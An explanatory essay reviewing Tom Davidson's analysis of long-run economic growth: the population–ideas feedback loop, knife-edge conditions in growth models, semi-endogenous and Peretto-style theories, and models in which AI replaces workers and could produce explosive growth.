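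After the transition, more output leads to richer and better educated people instead of more people. Davidson argued that this broke the loop and ended the acceleration. A rival explanation is that research became much harder in the twentieth century. Roodman's equations can be used to compare the two explanations by varying φ and whether labor responds to output. The table shows the exponent m with and without that response, using exponents of 0.4 for capital, 0.5 for labor and 0.1 for land. Growth accelerates only where m is above 1.

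| φ as Roodman defines it | m if labor responds to output | m if labor does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| −1 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| −3 (about the twentieth-century estimate) | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| −9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With φ at −3, growth accelerates only if more output still leads to more people. Once labor stopped responding to output, growth would not have accelerated even if research had been much easier, with φ at −1. While labor did respond, growth would have accelerated unless φ had fallen to −9. These results agree with Davidson's conclusion that the demographic transition was the crucial factor. The result is even clearer in models where people are the only input to research, because growth can then accelerate without a population response only if φ is above 1. Kremer ruled that out for the modern period. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during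 the nineteenth century, and with φ above 1 it would have had to rise by more than another 1.5 points during the twentieth.

The table also shows that capital and technology together can still have increasing returns when labor does not respond, because their exponents in production, 0.4 and 1, add up to more than 1. Davidson's summary says there were no increasing returns to capital and technology alone, but he states more exactly in a note that the returns were too small to overcome the rising difficulty of research. His argument therefore depends on research having been hard enough. In the table, this means φ must be below about −0.7, which is equivalent to roughly 0.3 when researchers are the input. Kremer's own estimate of 0.4 is slightly above that limit, and if it were right, the demographic transition might not have been enough to stop the acceleration.

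Even with the loop intact, growth in the twentieth century might have accelerated less than the term "super-exponential growth" suggests. At 3 percent a year, GWP doubles about five times in 120 years. With φ at −3, five doublings would have raised growth from 3 percent to about 4.7 percent.

The date of 1880 applies to the richer countries. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, world population growth peaked only in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and has since fallen by half. So for most of the twentieth century, world population growth was still speeding up while output per person in the richest countries grew steadily. Both could happen at once because most frontier researchers lived in countries that had already gone through the demographic transition. For the world as a whole, though, the loop ended gradually.

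Davidson thought it reasonable to be unsure why the acceleration ended. If it ended because research became harder, he argued, explosive growth would still be possible, because research could become easier again. This case is weaker than the one based on the demographic transition, because it relies on a change in φ that nobody can predict. If the demographic transition was the cause, explosive growth would require output to be able to produce workers again.

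### Five regions that lost contact

It is hard to test with world data whether more people produce more ideas, because population and technology rose together and either could have driven the other. Comparing countries does not help much, since they copy one another's inventions. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, little of it invented in Belgium. A test therefore needs societies that could not share ideas.

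Kremer found such a case at the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea over the land bridges between several parts of the world. He assumed all regions began with similar technology and the same population density, so a region with more land had more people. The model predicts that the larger regions would have more advanced technology and denser populations by 1500, when contact resumed.

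| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked some of the tools used on the Australian mainland, including the boomerang and stone tools with handles. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited and 1 in 120 for all five.

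Tasmanians also lost the skill of making bone tools, which archaeological finds show they once had. Kremer suggested that a small population may find too few new ideas to replace the ones it forgets. An economy with increasing returns can decline in this way. He found a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, which were less completely isolated. Britain fell behind the continent after the sea separated them around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking.

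The odds of 1 in 120 overstate the evidence, because factors other than population could have produced the ranking. Davidson noted that Eurasia seems to have started with more domesticable plants and animals than Australia. This alone might explain why Australians did not take up farming, and a larger landmass is more likely to contain useful species. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Kremer also had no figures for the regions' populations in 10,000 BCE, so he used land area instead. He counted Africa south of the Sahara as part of the Old World, although contact across the desert was very limited.

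The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than their sizes. Kremer set research productivity to match the Old World's density in 1500. The model then predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual 0.36. The productivity he set was also about six times his main estimate from world population data. He suggested that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality might explain the gaps, or that his simplest equation for ideas might be wrong. The comparison supports the claim that more people find more ideas, but it provides little evidence on whether the loop was strong enough to make growth accelerate.

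### One jump, or a series of them

Most economists who write about very long-run growth describe a structural change around the industrial revolution rather than a smooth acceleration. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, people at first produce with methods that need a lot of land, so a growing population meets diminishing returns and income stays low. Technology improves at a rate the model takes as given. Once it is good enough, firms find it profitable to use methods that need less land, and income per person starts to grow without any feedback from people to ideas.

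Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed a draft of Davidson's study, proposed a slower version, in which growth rose once, gradually, between 1500 and 1900. He argued that new ideas were not the main source of growth before the industrial revolution. He also found less evidence than Davidson did that growth accelerated before then.

Kremer's data can be used to support either side. Across 37 periods since one million BCE, each additional billion people is associated with population growth about half a percentage point a year faster, and this relation accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth. But the recent periods, when growth was fastest, dominate that result. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the share fell to 62 percent. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. Growth therefore sped up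 before the industrial revolution, but it only doubled, while by his figures the average population was more than ten times as large. In his simplest model, growth is proportional to population, so it should have risen about tenfold.

Statistical tests for a break in 1800 gave mixed results. Kremer found no break in the full data but found one when he left out the years after 1960, and he thought it plausible that people became better at research around 1800. Roodman's model gives stronger evidence of a break because it underestimated growth during the industrial revolution. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the outcomes simulated from earlier data. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then had data on the earlier faster growth. Roodman took three high results in a row as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the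 past.

Davidson concluded that increasing returns probably played an important role, but that there were also important structural changes around the industrial revolution. He said he had not spent much time on which mattered more. The ancient data are too uncertain to settle that question.

If growth rose in a single jump rather than accelerating smoothly, another rise before 2100 is less likely, because there is no trend to extend, but it is still possible. Someone who holds the single-jump view has to explain why growth jumped in the past but cannot do so again, and the invention of farming around 10,000 BCE looks like an earlier jump. In the Hansen and Prescott model, growth rises because production stops depending on a fixed supply of land. Davidson suggested that the supply of human workers may now limit growth as land once did, and that advanced AI could remove the limit. This argument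 is an analogy with one past event, and the models of the loop between output, people and ideas do not support it.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) treated history as a series of growth modes. He described GWP over two million years as a sum of exponential terms, each with its own constant growth rate:

Y = c₁·e^(g₁t) + c₂·e^(g₂t) + c₃·e^(g₃t) + …

A term that starts very small but grows fast has no visible effect for a long time and then quickly becomes larger than the others. The growth rate is steady while one term dominates and rises when the next takes over. These changes correspond to the spread of toolmaking, farming and industry. Unlike Roodman's power law, this equation fits a century of steady growth well, because growth should be steady between two changes. It does not explain the growth rates or the order in which the modes appear.

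Hanson used the speed and timing of past changes in growth mode to estimate the next. According to Roodman, he suggested that the economy would then double in a matter of days. Even doubling every 30 days would multiply output about 4,600-fold in a year, far more than the 30 percent annual growth that Davidson asked about. But the estimate rests on only two past changes, from toolmaking to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson's equation also does not identify what would start a new mode, so the steady growth of the last century is not evidence for or against one.

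## Why growth has been steady since 1900

Growth stopped accelerating when higher output no longer led to more people, but that does not explain why output per person at the frontier kept growing by about 2 percent a year instead of fading. Models that assume a constant rate of technological progress do not explain this either, because the constant rate is what needs explaining. Economists have therefore looked for endogenous growth models, in which investment, education or research produces the progress.

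In most of these models, growth stays constant only if some parameter has one exact value. Growth fades toward zero if the value is slightly lower, and accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date if it is slightly higher. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. They call the objection to it the linearity critique, because the required value usually makes some relation in the model exactly linear.

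### Two models that need an exact value

The simplest example is the AK model, which Marvin Frankel proposed in 1962. Output is

Y = A·K^α·(B·L)^(1−α)

where A is a constant and B is the productivity of each worker. Productivity rises as a by-product of investment:

B = (K/L)^γ

Frankel set γ to 1, so that doubling the capital per worker doubles B. The number of workers then cancels out and the equation becomes Y = A·K. Capital no longer has diminishing returns, so output grows at the constant rate sA − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. For other values of γ and a constant number of workers, output is proportional to K^(α + γ(1−α)). If α is 0.4, this exponent is 0.94 when γ is 0.9 and 1.06 when γ is 1.1.

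The second example is the equation for new ideas, dA/dt = δ·A^φ·X^λ, in which Romer set φ to 1. Both models in the table start at 2 percent growth, with a constant number of workers and researchers and no depreciation of capital. For the ideas equation, the table shows the growth of technology.

| Model | Parameter | Growth after 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | γ = 0.9 | 1.8% | Fades toward zero |
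| AK | γ = 1 | 2.0% | Stays at 2% |
| AK | γ = 1.1 | 2.3% | Infinite output after about 880 years |
| Ideas | φ = 0.9 | 1.7% | Fades toward zero |
| Ideas | φ = 1 | 2.0% | Stays at 2% |
| Ideas | φ = 1.1 | 2.5% | Infinite technology after 500 years |

After a century the cases still look much alike, and ordinary swings in growth would hide most of the difference. A hundred years of steady growth therefore cannot show that a parameter is exactly 1. For the same reason, the knife-edge problem alone is little help in forecasting growth before 2100. That forecast depends on how far the parameter is from 1.

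Davidson saw no reason to expect either parameter to be exactly 1. In the AK model, γ combines two separate effects: workers produce more when they have more equipment, and firms copy the methods that other firms learn by using new equipment. Nothing makes the two add up to exactly 1. Davidson quotes Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, who wrote in 1994 that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". Frankel's model also has the strange implication that additional workers add nothing to output.

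φ depends on two opposing effects, since easy discoveries run out but earlier discoveries help later research. Davidson compared hoping that these effects cancel exactly to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the other a broken leg and expecting an even match. Robert Lucas's 1988 model, in which growth comes from people's skills, has the same problem because it requires that someone who knows twice as much learns exactly twice as fast.

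The research record is stronger evidence against a φ of 1, which would make the growth rate of technology proportional to research effort, or to a power of it. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, estimate that the number of researchers in advanced countries grew 4.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2007, roughly a tenfold increase. If twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, technology should have been improving ten times as fast by the end of the period, but it was not improving anywhere near that fast. Later models avoid this prediction by letting the number of products grow with population, so that the number of researchers per product stays constant. But the number of products then has to grow in exact proportion to population, and φ still has to be exactly 1.

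### Growiec's proof

In 2007, the economist Jakub Growiec, who later reviewed a draft of Davidson's study, published a proof that any model producing constant exponential growth must contain a knife-edge condition. Typical parameter values do not satisfy this condition, and adding higher-order equations to the model does not remove it. The proof, based on his working paper *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, extends a 2004 result by Christiaans that applied to fewer models.

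The proof does not show that all such conditions are implausible. Growiec argued that a linear relation is not a valid reason to reject a model, and he agreed with Davidson on this in private discussions. Constant returns to labor, capital and land together also require exponents that add up to exactly 1, but the example of the copied factories gives good reason to expect this. An exact value can also result from feedback. In Galor and Weil's model, faster growth lowers births, which slows growth again, and slower growth has the opposite effect. Davidson did not think this describes the coming century, because the United Nations expects fertility to keep falling, but it is an example of a model that meets the conditions of the proof without depending on luck.

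Growiec's *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* extends the argument beyond steady growth to any path that follows a regular mathematical form, such as a logistic curve. A forecaster who rejects steady growth on these grounds therefore cannot simply replace it with a smooth acceleration.

### Growth that depends on the number of researchers

Semi-endogenous growth models, as Charles Jones named them in 1995 according to Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), set φ below 1 rather than at 1. Technology then grows at the rate δ·X^λ / A^(1−φ), which stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. If research effort X grows at the rate n, the numerator grows at λ·n and the denominator at (1−φ)·g, where g is the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives the long-run rate, g = λ·n / (1−φ).

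Growth returns to this rate by itself. If technology improves faster than the formula implies, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and progress slows. If technology improves more slowly, the reverse happens and progress speeds up. An exponentially growing research force therefore gives steady growth for any φ below 1. With λ at 1 and n at 4.2 percent, moving φ from −1.6 to −1.7 lowers long-run growth only from about 1.62 to 1.56 percent.

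The knife-edge condition remains, because the number of researchers has to grow exponentially. Jones defended this assumption in 1997, arguing that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Davidson accepted it as a rough description of the past century. Dalgaard and Kreiner stress that lasting growth depends on population, since it is hard to think of anything else that people cannot produce and that can keep growing forever.

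Fernald and Jones used this kind of model to divide the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 2007, about 2 percent a year, into its sources:

- The rising share of workers who do research in advanced countries contributed 1.2 percentage points, or 58 percent of the total.
- Better education and other improvements in the quality of labor contributed 0.4 points, or 20 percent.
- Growth in the number of people contributed 0.4 points, or 21 percent.

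The share of workers doing research cannot rise forever, and Americans born after 1950 have gained much less schooling over their parents than earlier generations did. Only population growth can keep contributing, and it will contribute less if birth rates keep falling. Fernald and Jones concluded that most growth of the past half century came from temporary changes.

This accounting describes what the growth of the last century consisted of if semi-endogenous theory is right. It does not test the theory, because it assumes the theory is true. Fernald and Jones estimated that technology grew by 1.61 percent a year, divided this by the 4.2 percent growth in researchers, and took the result, 0.38, as the value of 1/(1−φ). Any record of steady technology growth with a growing research force would have given some value.

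Population growth slowed during the twentieth century, but growth in frontier income did not slow noticeably until about 2000. Davidson considered this only weak evidence against the theory, because the research share, education and access to skilled jobs all rose during the same period and more countries reached the frontier. But if these temporary changes happened to make up for slowing population growth, the steady 2 percent growth was partly a coincidence, which weakens the theory's explanation of it. Davidson acknowledged that good evidence for or against any growth theory is very hard to get.

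Davidson nevertheless put the probability that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth in income at about 75 percent. This explanation includes models other than Jones's. In a 1962 model by Kenneth Arrow, workers become more productive as total capital grows. Their productivity B equals K^γ, where K is total capital and γ is below 1. Income per person then grows at γ/(1−γ) times the growth rate of the labor force, even without deliberate research. If the labor force stops growing, income per person does too.

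### What a shrinking population would do

With Fernald and Jones's value of 0.38, if the number of researchers stopped growing while technology was improving by 1.6 percent a year, that rate would halve in about 24 years and fall to 0.4 percent after 75. If the number of researchers instead fell by 1 percent a year, technology would never exceed about 1.9 times its starting level, because each generation would face harder problems with fewer people. These figures assume that advances in technology make further research harder to the same degree as in the past. Fernald and Jones warn that the shape of the equation for ideas could change in either direction at higher levels of technology.

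Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, studied what happens if world population declines in the long run instead of leveling off. This may happen because women in high-income countries have fewer than two children on average. In standard models, living standards then stagnate while the population shrinks toward zero, and even good policy can fail to prevent this if it comes too late. In slides commenting on the paper, Samuel Kortum (2022), who had built his own semi-endogenous growth model in 1997, pictured the last million people on earth as "only 2.7 times richer than us" and asked whether population size is really the key to technological progress.

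Population forecasts have fallen since Davidson wrote. The main United Nations projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion by 2056 if current trends continue, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report on their 2026 study. They think world fertility is probably already below the level that keeps population constant. Their forecast is close to the United Nations' low-fertility scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, does not expect the main projection to fall that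 far.

The number of researchers can keep growing for some time after the population stops growing. Fernald and Jones point to China, which produced almost no science and engineering doctorates in 1978 but 25 percent more than the United States in 2010. They expected China, India and other emerging economies to keep the number of researchers growing quickly for several decades. That would only delay the slowdown, because the research share of the workforce cannot exceed 100 percent. Even without allowing for slower population growth, a 2017 projection by Kruse-Andersen using a semi-endogenous model gives average growth in income per person of only 0.45 percent a year until 2100.

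### Peretto's alternative

The economist Pietro Peretto has tried to explain steady growth without an exact parameter value and without a growing population. Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth* (Davidson dates the paper 2020), describes an economy of N firms with an average technology level Z:

1. Firms invest in better technology. Returns to Z are increasing, so if N were constant, growth would accelerate and output would become infinite at a finite date.
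2. A larger market makes it profitable to start new firms.
3. The new firms divide the market and spread research over more places, so each firm's technology improves more slowly.
4. New firms keep entering until the return on each firm's research is constant, and growth settles at a constant rate.

Steady growth then holds for a range of parameter values, and the economy returns to it after a disturbance. A review article accepted that the paper solves the knife-edge problem. Davidson called the paper an impressive technical contribution but gave three reasons to doubt that it does.

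He suspected that the model has a knife-edge condition in the fixed cost that each firm pays to produce anything, which Peretto assumed to be proportional to Z. In private correspondence, Peretto confirmed that a cost proportional to Z^0.9 would not give exponential growth, and thought that Z^1.1 probably would not either. Growiec also found this a plausible place for the condition, though nobody had worked through the mathematics. An exponent of exactly 1 might still be reasonable, because otherwise fixed costs could become either none or all of the cost of production.

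His second doubt was about new firms. In the model, banning new products would lead to infinite output if people kept investing a constant share of output in technology. Starting companies would therefore greatly reduce long-run welfare, which is hard to believe.

Davidson's remaining doubt was that this explanation requires the number of firms to grow faster than population. In many industries, including search engines, chips and pharmaceuticals, a few companies hold large market shares. The "firms" could stand for products instead, but he was not sure the number of products grows fast enough either.

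*Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) gives newer evidence for this approach. Its model allows increasing, constant or decreasing returns to firms' knowledge, and the entry of new firms offsets whichever applies. Massari and Peretto estimated the model's equation on data from a panel of countries since the industrial revolution and found increasing returns. Since growth has not exploded, this supports the claim that something has been offsetting those returns. The estimate covers only the returns to knowledge, so it does not settle Davidson's doubt about the fixed cost.

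If Peretto's approach is right, an end to population growth need not slow growth in income. *Through scarcity to prosperity* presents a related model of population and natural resources, in which population growth first makes markets large enough for innovation to be profitable, and knowledge accumulation then becomes the only source of growth. New firms entering the market might also absorb some of the increasing returns that advanced AI would create. Davidson's forecasts of slowing growth and of explosive growth would then both have less support.

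### Slower growth as the default

Without AI that can replace workers, Davidson's default forecast is that growth in income per person will slow this century. He still gives steady growth a substantial probability, because a mechanism that economists have not identified might be producing it. His appendix on these models gives two figures and does not explain the difference between them. At the start, he gives a probability of about 20 percent that some mechanism will keep growth exponential until 2100. At the end, he gives a probability of about 25 percent that frontier income per person will keep growing by about 2 percent a year until 2100, even as population growth slows.

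Because steady growth is hard to explain, Davidson also thought it might be temporary. It could be a transition from the acceleration before 1900 to a slowdown after 2000, or a pause in a longer acceleration. He therefore considered a wider range of futures plausible, though the theory alone does not show which is more likely.

Semi-endogenous theory predicts a slowdown only while people do the research. If machines could replace workers in research and production, research effort would grow with investment, and in Davidson's analysis the same model then gives accelerating growth. Someone who accepts his 75 percent figure therefore has more reason to expect both a slowdown without such AI and an acceleration with it.

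## What happens to growth if machines can replace workers

The central premise of the argument for explosive growth is that, with sufficiently capable AI, more output would again lead to more workers, as it did before 1880. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, labor is probably the only important input that people cannot readily increase as the economy grows.

### AI as labor and AI as capital

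Davidson imagines that Google announces tomorrow that it has built AI robots able to do any task a human worker can, at lower cost. He calls this AI robot scenario an extreme fiction, but it is easy to put into a growth model. Total labor becomes the sum of human labor and robot labor. Firms build robots out of output, and robots wear out, so the number of robots R follows the same equation as other capital:

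dR/dt = s·Y − δ·R

If machines can replace workers, labor becomes accumulable again, meaning that more output can produce more labor. More ideas raise output, the extra output is used to build more robots, and the robots produce more ideas. Growth accelerated the last time labor was accumulable, so by default Davidson expects it to accelerate again.

Building robots in factories would also remove a limit on how fast the workforce can grow, which existed even before birth rates began to fall. In Jones's model of the industrial revolution, parents spend a fixed amount of time on each child, so population can never grow faster than a certain rate. Other technologies, including simulations of human brains on computers and artificial wombs, could have a similar effect, but Davidson concentrated on AI.

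He also treats AI as a form of capital. In his laptop example, additional laptops stop raising output once nobody is free to use them. AI systems could replace both the laptop and its user, so further investment would keep raising output. Economists can represent this in the growth models they designed for the period since 1900 by changing one assumption, so that capital substitutes more easily for labor. Capital then earns a larger share of income, output responds more strongly to investment, and growth speeds up.

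### When machines do part of the work

In a model that Davidson adapted from Philippe Aghion and co-authors (2017), people and machines work side by side, both in producing goods and in research:

Y = A^η·K^α·L_Y^γ·W^(1−α−γ)

dA/dt = A^φ·K^β·L_A^λ·W^(1−β−λ)

Capital grows through investment as before. L_Y is the number of workers who produce goods and L_A the number of researchers. W is a fixed input such as land or the yearly supply of sunlight, which Davidson added to make the model more cautious. The exponent η measures how strongly technology raises output, and β how strongly research depends on capital such as computers and laboratory equipment. Growth accelerates if

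ηβ/(1−α) > 1 − φ

The left side measures how strongly better technology leads, through investment, to more research. The right side measures how quickly research becomes harder. Davidson set η to 1 and φ to −2, close to the estimate of −2.1 by Bloom and co-authors, so the right side is 3. He used a capital share of 0.4 for both α and β, which makes the left side 0.67. Suppose that technology doubles while the number of workers stays the same:

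1. Output doubles, and so does investment. The capital stock grows until output per unit of capital is back at its old level, which happens once there is 3.2 times as much capital.
2. The additional capital raises the input to research by a factor of 3.2^0.4, or 1.6.
3. With φ at −2, research input has to rise eightfold to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

Research input therefore falls far short, and growth slows unless the number of researchers also increases. The next table shows the same calculation for larger capital shares, assuming the share is the same in goods production and research.

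| Capital share | ηβ/(1−α) | Growth of capital when technology doubles | Growth of research input | Growth needed for steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.75 | 3 | 16-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1,024-fold | 512-fold | 8-fold |

When capital's exponent is 0.75, the loop is just strong enough to keep growth constant without more workers. Above that, growth accelerates. If machines took over all human work, capital's exponent would be 1 minus the exponent on fixed inputs. In this model, full automation therefore leads to accelerating growth as long as the exponent on fixed inputs is below a quarter.

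According to Davidson, the capital share has risen by 5 percent in twenty years. He thought it unlikely to reach 0.75 within the next couple of decades, but possible by the end of the century. Even if he meant 5 percentage points, a rise from 0.4 to 0.75 at that pace would take about 140 years, so it could happen by 2100 only if the share rose much faster. The figures for research are also uncertain. The capital share of 0.4 is for the whole economy, and Bloom and co-authors estimated φ with researchers as the only input. Davidson noted that counting capital as well might change the estimate somewhat. Philip Trammell, who had reviewed a draft of the study, found and corrected an error in Davidson's original proof of the condition.

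A simpler model gives a similar threshold. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assumed that AI can do all work, so output depends only on technology and a stock of capital that includes AI workers. Growth accelerates in their model if the exponent on this capital is above 0.68, so it would speed up even if fixed inputs had an exponent of almost a third. With the same estimate of how fast research gets harder, the threshold in Davidson's model is about 0.76, which is higher because he assumed that fixed inputs also limit research.

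### How easily capital can stand in for labor

The Cobb-Douglas equation assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. This number measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms increase the amount of capital per worker by σ percent. A more general equation allows σ to take any value:

F(K, L) = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

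Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The weight a sets how important capital is at the starting point. In the table, a is 0.4, and the economy starts with one unit of capital and one unit of labor that together produce one unit of output.

| σ | Output with 100 times the capital and the same workers | Capital needed to keep output at 1 with half the workers | Capital needed with no workers |
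|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | Impossible |
| 2 | 21 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Infinite (perfect substitution) | 41 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

If σ is below 1, output cannot rise above a ceiling (1.67 in this example), however much capital people accumulate, because machines are useful only with workers to operate them. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and some amount of capital can do the work of everyone. Perfect substitution is a much stronger assumption than σ above 1, because it means that a fixed number of machines replaces each worker, however many workers have already gone. With σ at 2, by contrast, replacing the first half of the workforce takes 1.1 additional units of capital and the rest takes another 4.2, because the remaining work suits machines less well.

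Even with an elasticity above 1, growth can keep accelerating only if technology also improves. With σ at 2 and constant technology, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates and levels off at 16 percent of its starting value. Investment can then produce steady growth at best, and none if the lower output is not enough to replace worn-out machines.

Davidson put the CES function into both equations of the previous model, with one elasticity for goods and another for research:

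Y = A^η·F(K, L)^α·W^(1−α)

dA/dt = A^φ·F(K, L)^β·W^(1−β)

The exponents α and β now apply to capital and labor together, so both are 1 if there is no fixed input and 0.9 if the fixed input has an exponent of 0.1. As capital accumulates, F comes to depend only on capital if σ is above 1 and only on labor if σ is below 1. These substitutions give the conditions for accelerating growth, which the table applies with η = 1 and φ = −2.

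| σ in goods | σ in research | Growth accelerates if | With no fixed input (α = β = 0.9 replaced by 1) | With a fixed input (α = β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 | No | No |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 or α ≥ 1 | Yes | No |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | ηβ > 1 − φ | No (1 against 3) | No (0.9 against 3) |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | ηβ/(1−α) > 1 − φ | Yes | Yes (9 against 3) |

(For the last case, Davidson writes α + β = 0.9, but his result of 9 requires each of them to be 0.9.)

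If machines can replace workers in both goods production and research, growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and co-authors measured. If machines can replace only researchers, growth does not accelerate when ideas get harder to find that quickly, although Davidson had several reasons to expect explosive growth even then. If machines can replace only the workers who produce goods, the result depends on whether production needs a fixed input. Without one, output is proportional to technology times capital (A·K), and growth keeps rising as long as human researchers make any progress. With one, capital again has diminishing returns, and human researchers improve technology too slowly to make up for them.

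### Growth when technology improves by itself

These results use an equation for research, and economists disagree about its form. The economist William Nordhaus left it out. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in a journal in 2021, built a model in which technology improves at a constant rate g_A that the model does not explain, and in which it makes capital more productive:

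Y = F(A·K, L)

He regarded the ease of substitution between information and conventional inputs as the key question. If σ is above 1, capital does a growing share of the work, and the model approaches

Y = A·K

This is the form of Frankel's AK model, so capital again grows at the rate

g_K = s·A − δ

Output grows at g_K + g_A. Because A rises by a constant percentage each year, g_K rises too and eventually passes any level, including 30 percent a year. But it is finite at every date, so output never becomes infinite, unlike in Roodman's power law and in the cases where AI also does the research and growth becomes infinite at a particular date. If technology stops improving at some final level, growth stays constant at s times that level, minus δ, which could still be very fast.

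A is output per unit of capital here, so the equation for g_K gives a simple way to see what 30 percent growth requires. Suppose that people save a quarter of output and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. For capital to grow by 30 percent, output per unit of capital has to satisfy

0.25 × (Y/K) − 0.05 = 0.30

which gives Y/K = 1.4. A machine that costs $1,000 would have to add $1,400 to output every year, and so earn back its cost in less than nine months. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, which is a reasonable round number for a rich country today, a machine of that price adds only about $330. Output per unit of capital would have to rise about fourfold. If people saved half of output instead, it would have to reach only 0.7.

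How long this takes depends on what improves technology. In the next table, machines already do all the work of producing goods, there is no fixed input, the capital stock starts at three years of output, and the rates of saving and wear are the same as above. Except in the first and last rows, technology initially improves by 1.6 percent a year, Fernald and Jones's estimate for the United States.

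| What improves technology | Time until output grows by 30 percent a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Never (growth stays at 3.3 percent) |
| A constant number of human researchers, with φ = −2 | About 1,500 years |
| Steady progress of 1.6 percent a year | 87 years |
| AI researchers whose number grows with capital, with φ = −2 | About 55 years |
| Steady progress of 10 percent a year | 11 years |

Growth accelerates in every row but the first, but it reaches 30 percent within a century in only three. A model can therefore meet the condition for accelerating growth without producing explosive growth by 2100. Davidson also found that in models of the AI robot scenario, growth could take a few decades to reach 30 percent, because people first have to build enough machines to add noticeably to the human workforce. He suspected that in reality it would take years.

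The change could also be slow if σ is only slightly above 1. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Nordhaus illustrated his model with a constant number of workers, a σ of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth accelerated even though the pace of innovation stayed constant, while capital's share of income rose only slowly. This is because, in the CES function, raising capital's share from 40 to 90 percent requires the effective amount of capital per worker, A·K/L, to increase about 450,000-fold if σ is 1.25, but only about 180-fold if σ is 2. Nordhaus also compared the model with American data, which suggested that such an acceleration was not near.

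The result depends on constant returns to capital and labor together, and on technology that makes capital more productive. If technology improved only human labor, growth from accumulating capital would level off at a constant rate.

### The price of an AI worker

In these calculations, output per unit of capital starts at today's level and then rises gradually. If AI workers were cheap, it could rise much faster, because a dollar spent on an AI worker would add far more to output than a dollar spent on ordinary equipment does now. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap they would have to be. They used a Cobb-Douglas equation with exponents of 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for capital, held technology constant, and let people invest in both AI workers and ordinary capital. With figures for the American economy, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost c of an AI system that does the work of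 one person satisfies

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. With 10 percent it is about $5,600.

Erdil and Besiroglu then estimated the actual cost from the price of computing. At 2023 prices, a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 operations a year on machine learning hardware. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, had estimated in 2020 that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. A system that matches the brain would therefore cost about $15,000. A saving rate of 20 percent, which is normal in Western countries and lower than in Japan, China or Singapore, would then be just enough for explosive growth. They found that growth would still be explosive, though slightly slower, if investment took a few years to produce results.

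The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If an AI system needed ten times as much computing to do a person's work, it would cost $150,000, and people would have to save their entire output to reach 30 percent growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is cautious in assuming constant hardware prices, since computing has become steadily cheaper. They also assumed that software would use computing as efficiently as the brain does and that AI workers would be as productive as the average American worker. The calculation shows that explosive growth does not require better technology once such AI workers exist, but it gives no evidence that they will exist or when.

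### Land and other inputs that cannot grow

More machines cannot create more land, and the exponent on fixed inputs matters a great deal when technology improves at a constant rate from outside the model. For this case, Davidson used an equation based on a 2001 model by Robin Hanson:

Y = (A·K)^α·L^β·W^(1−α−β)

If the number of workers is constant, output settles at the growth rate

g = α·g_A/(1−α)

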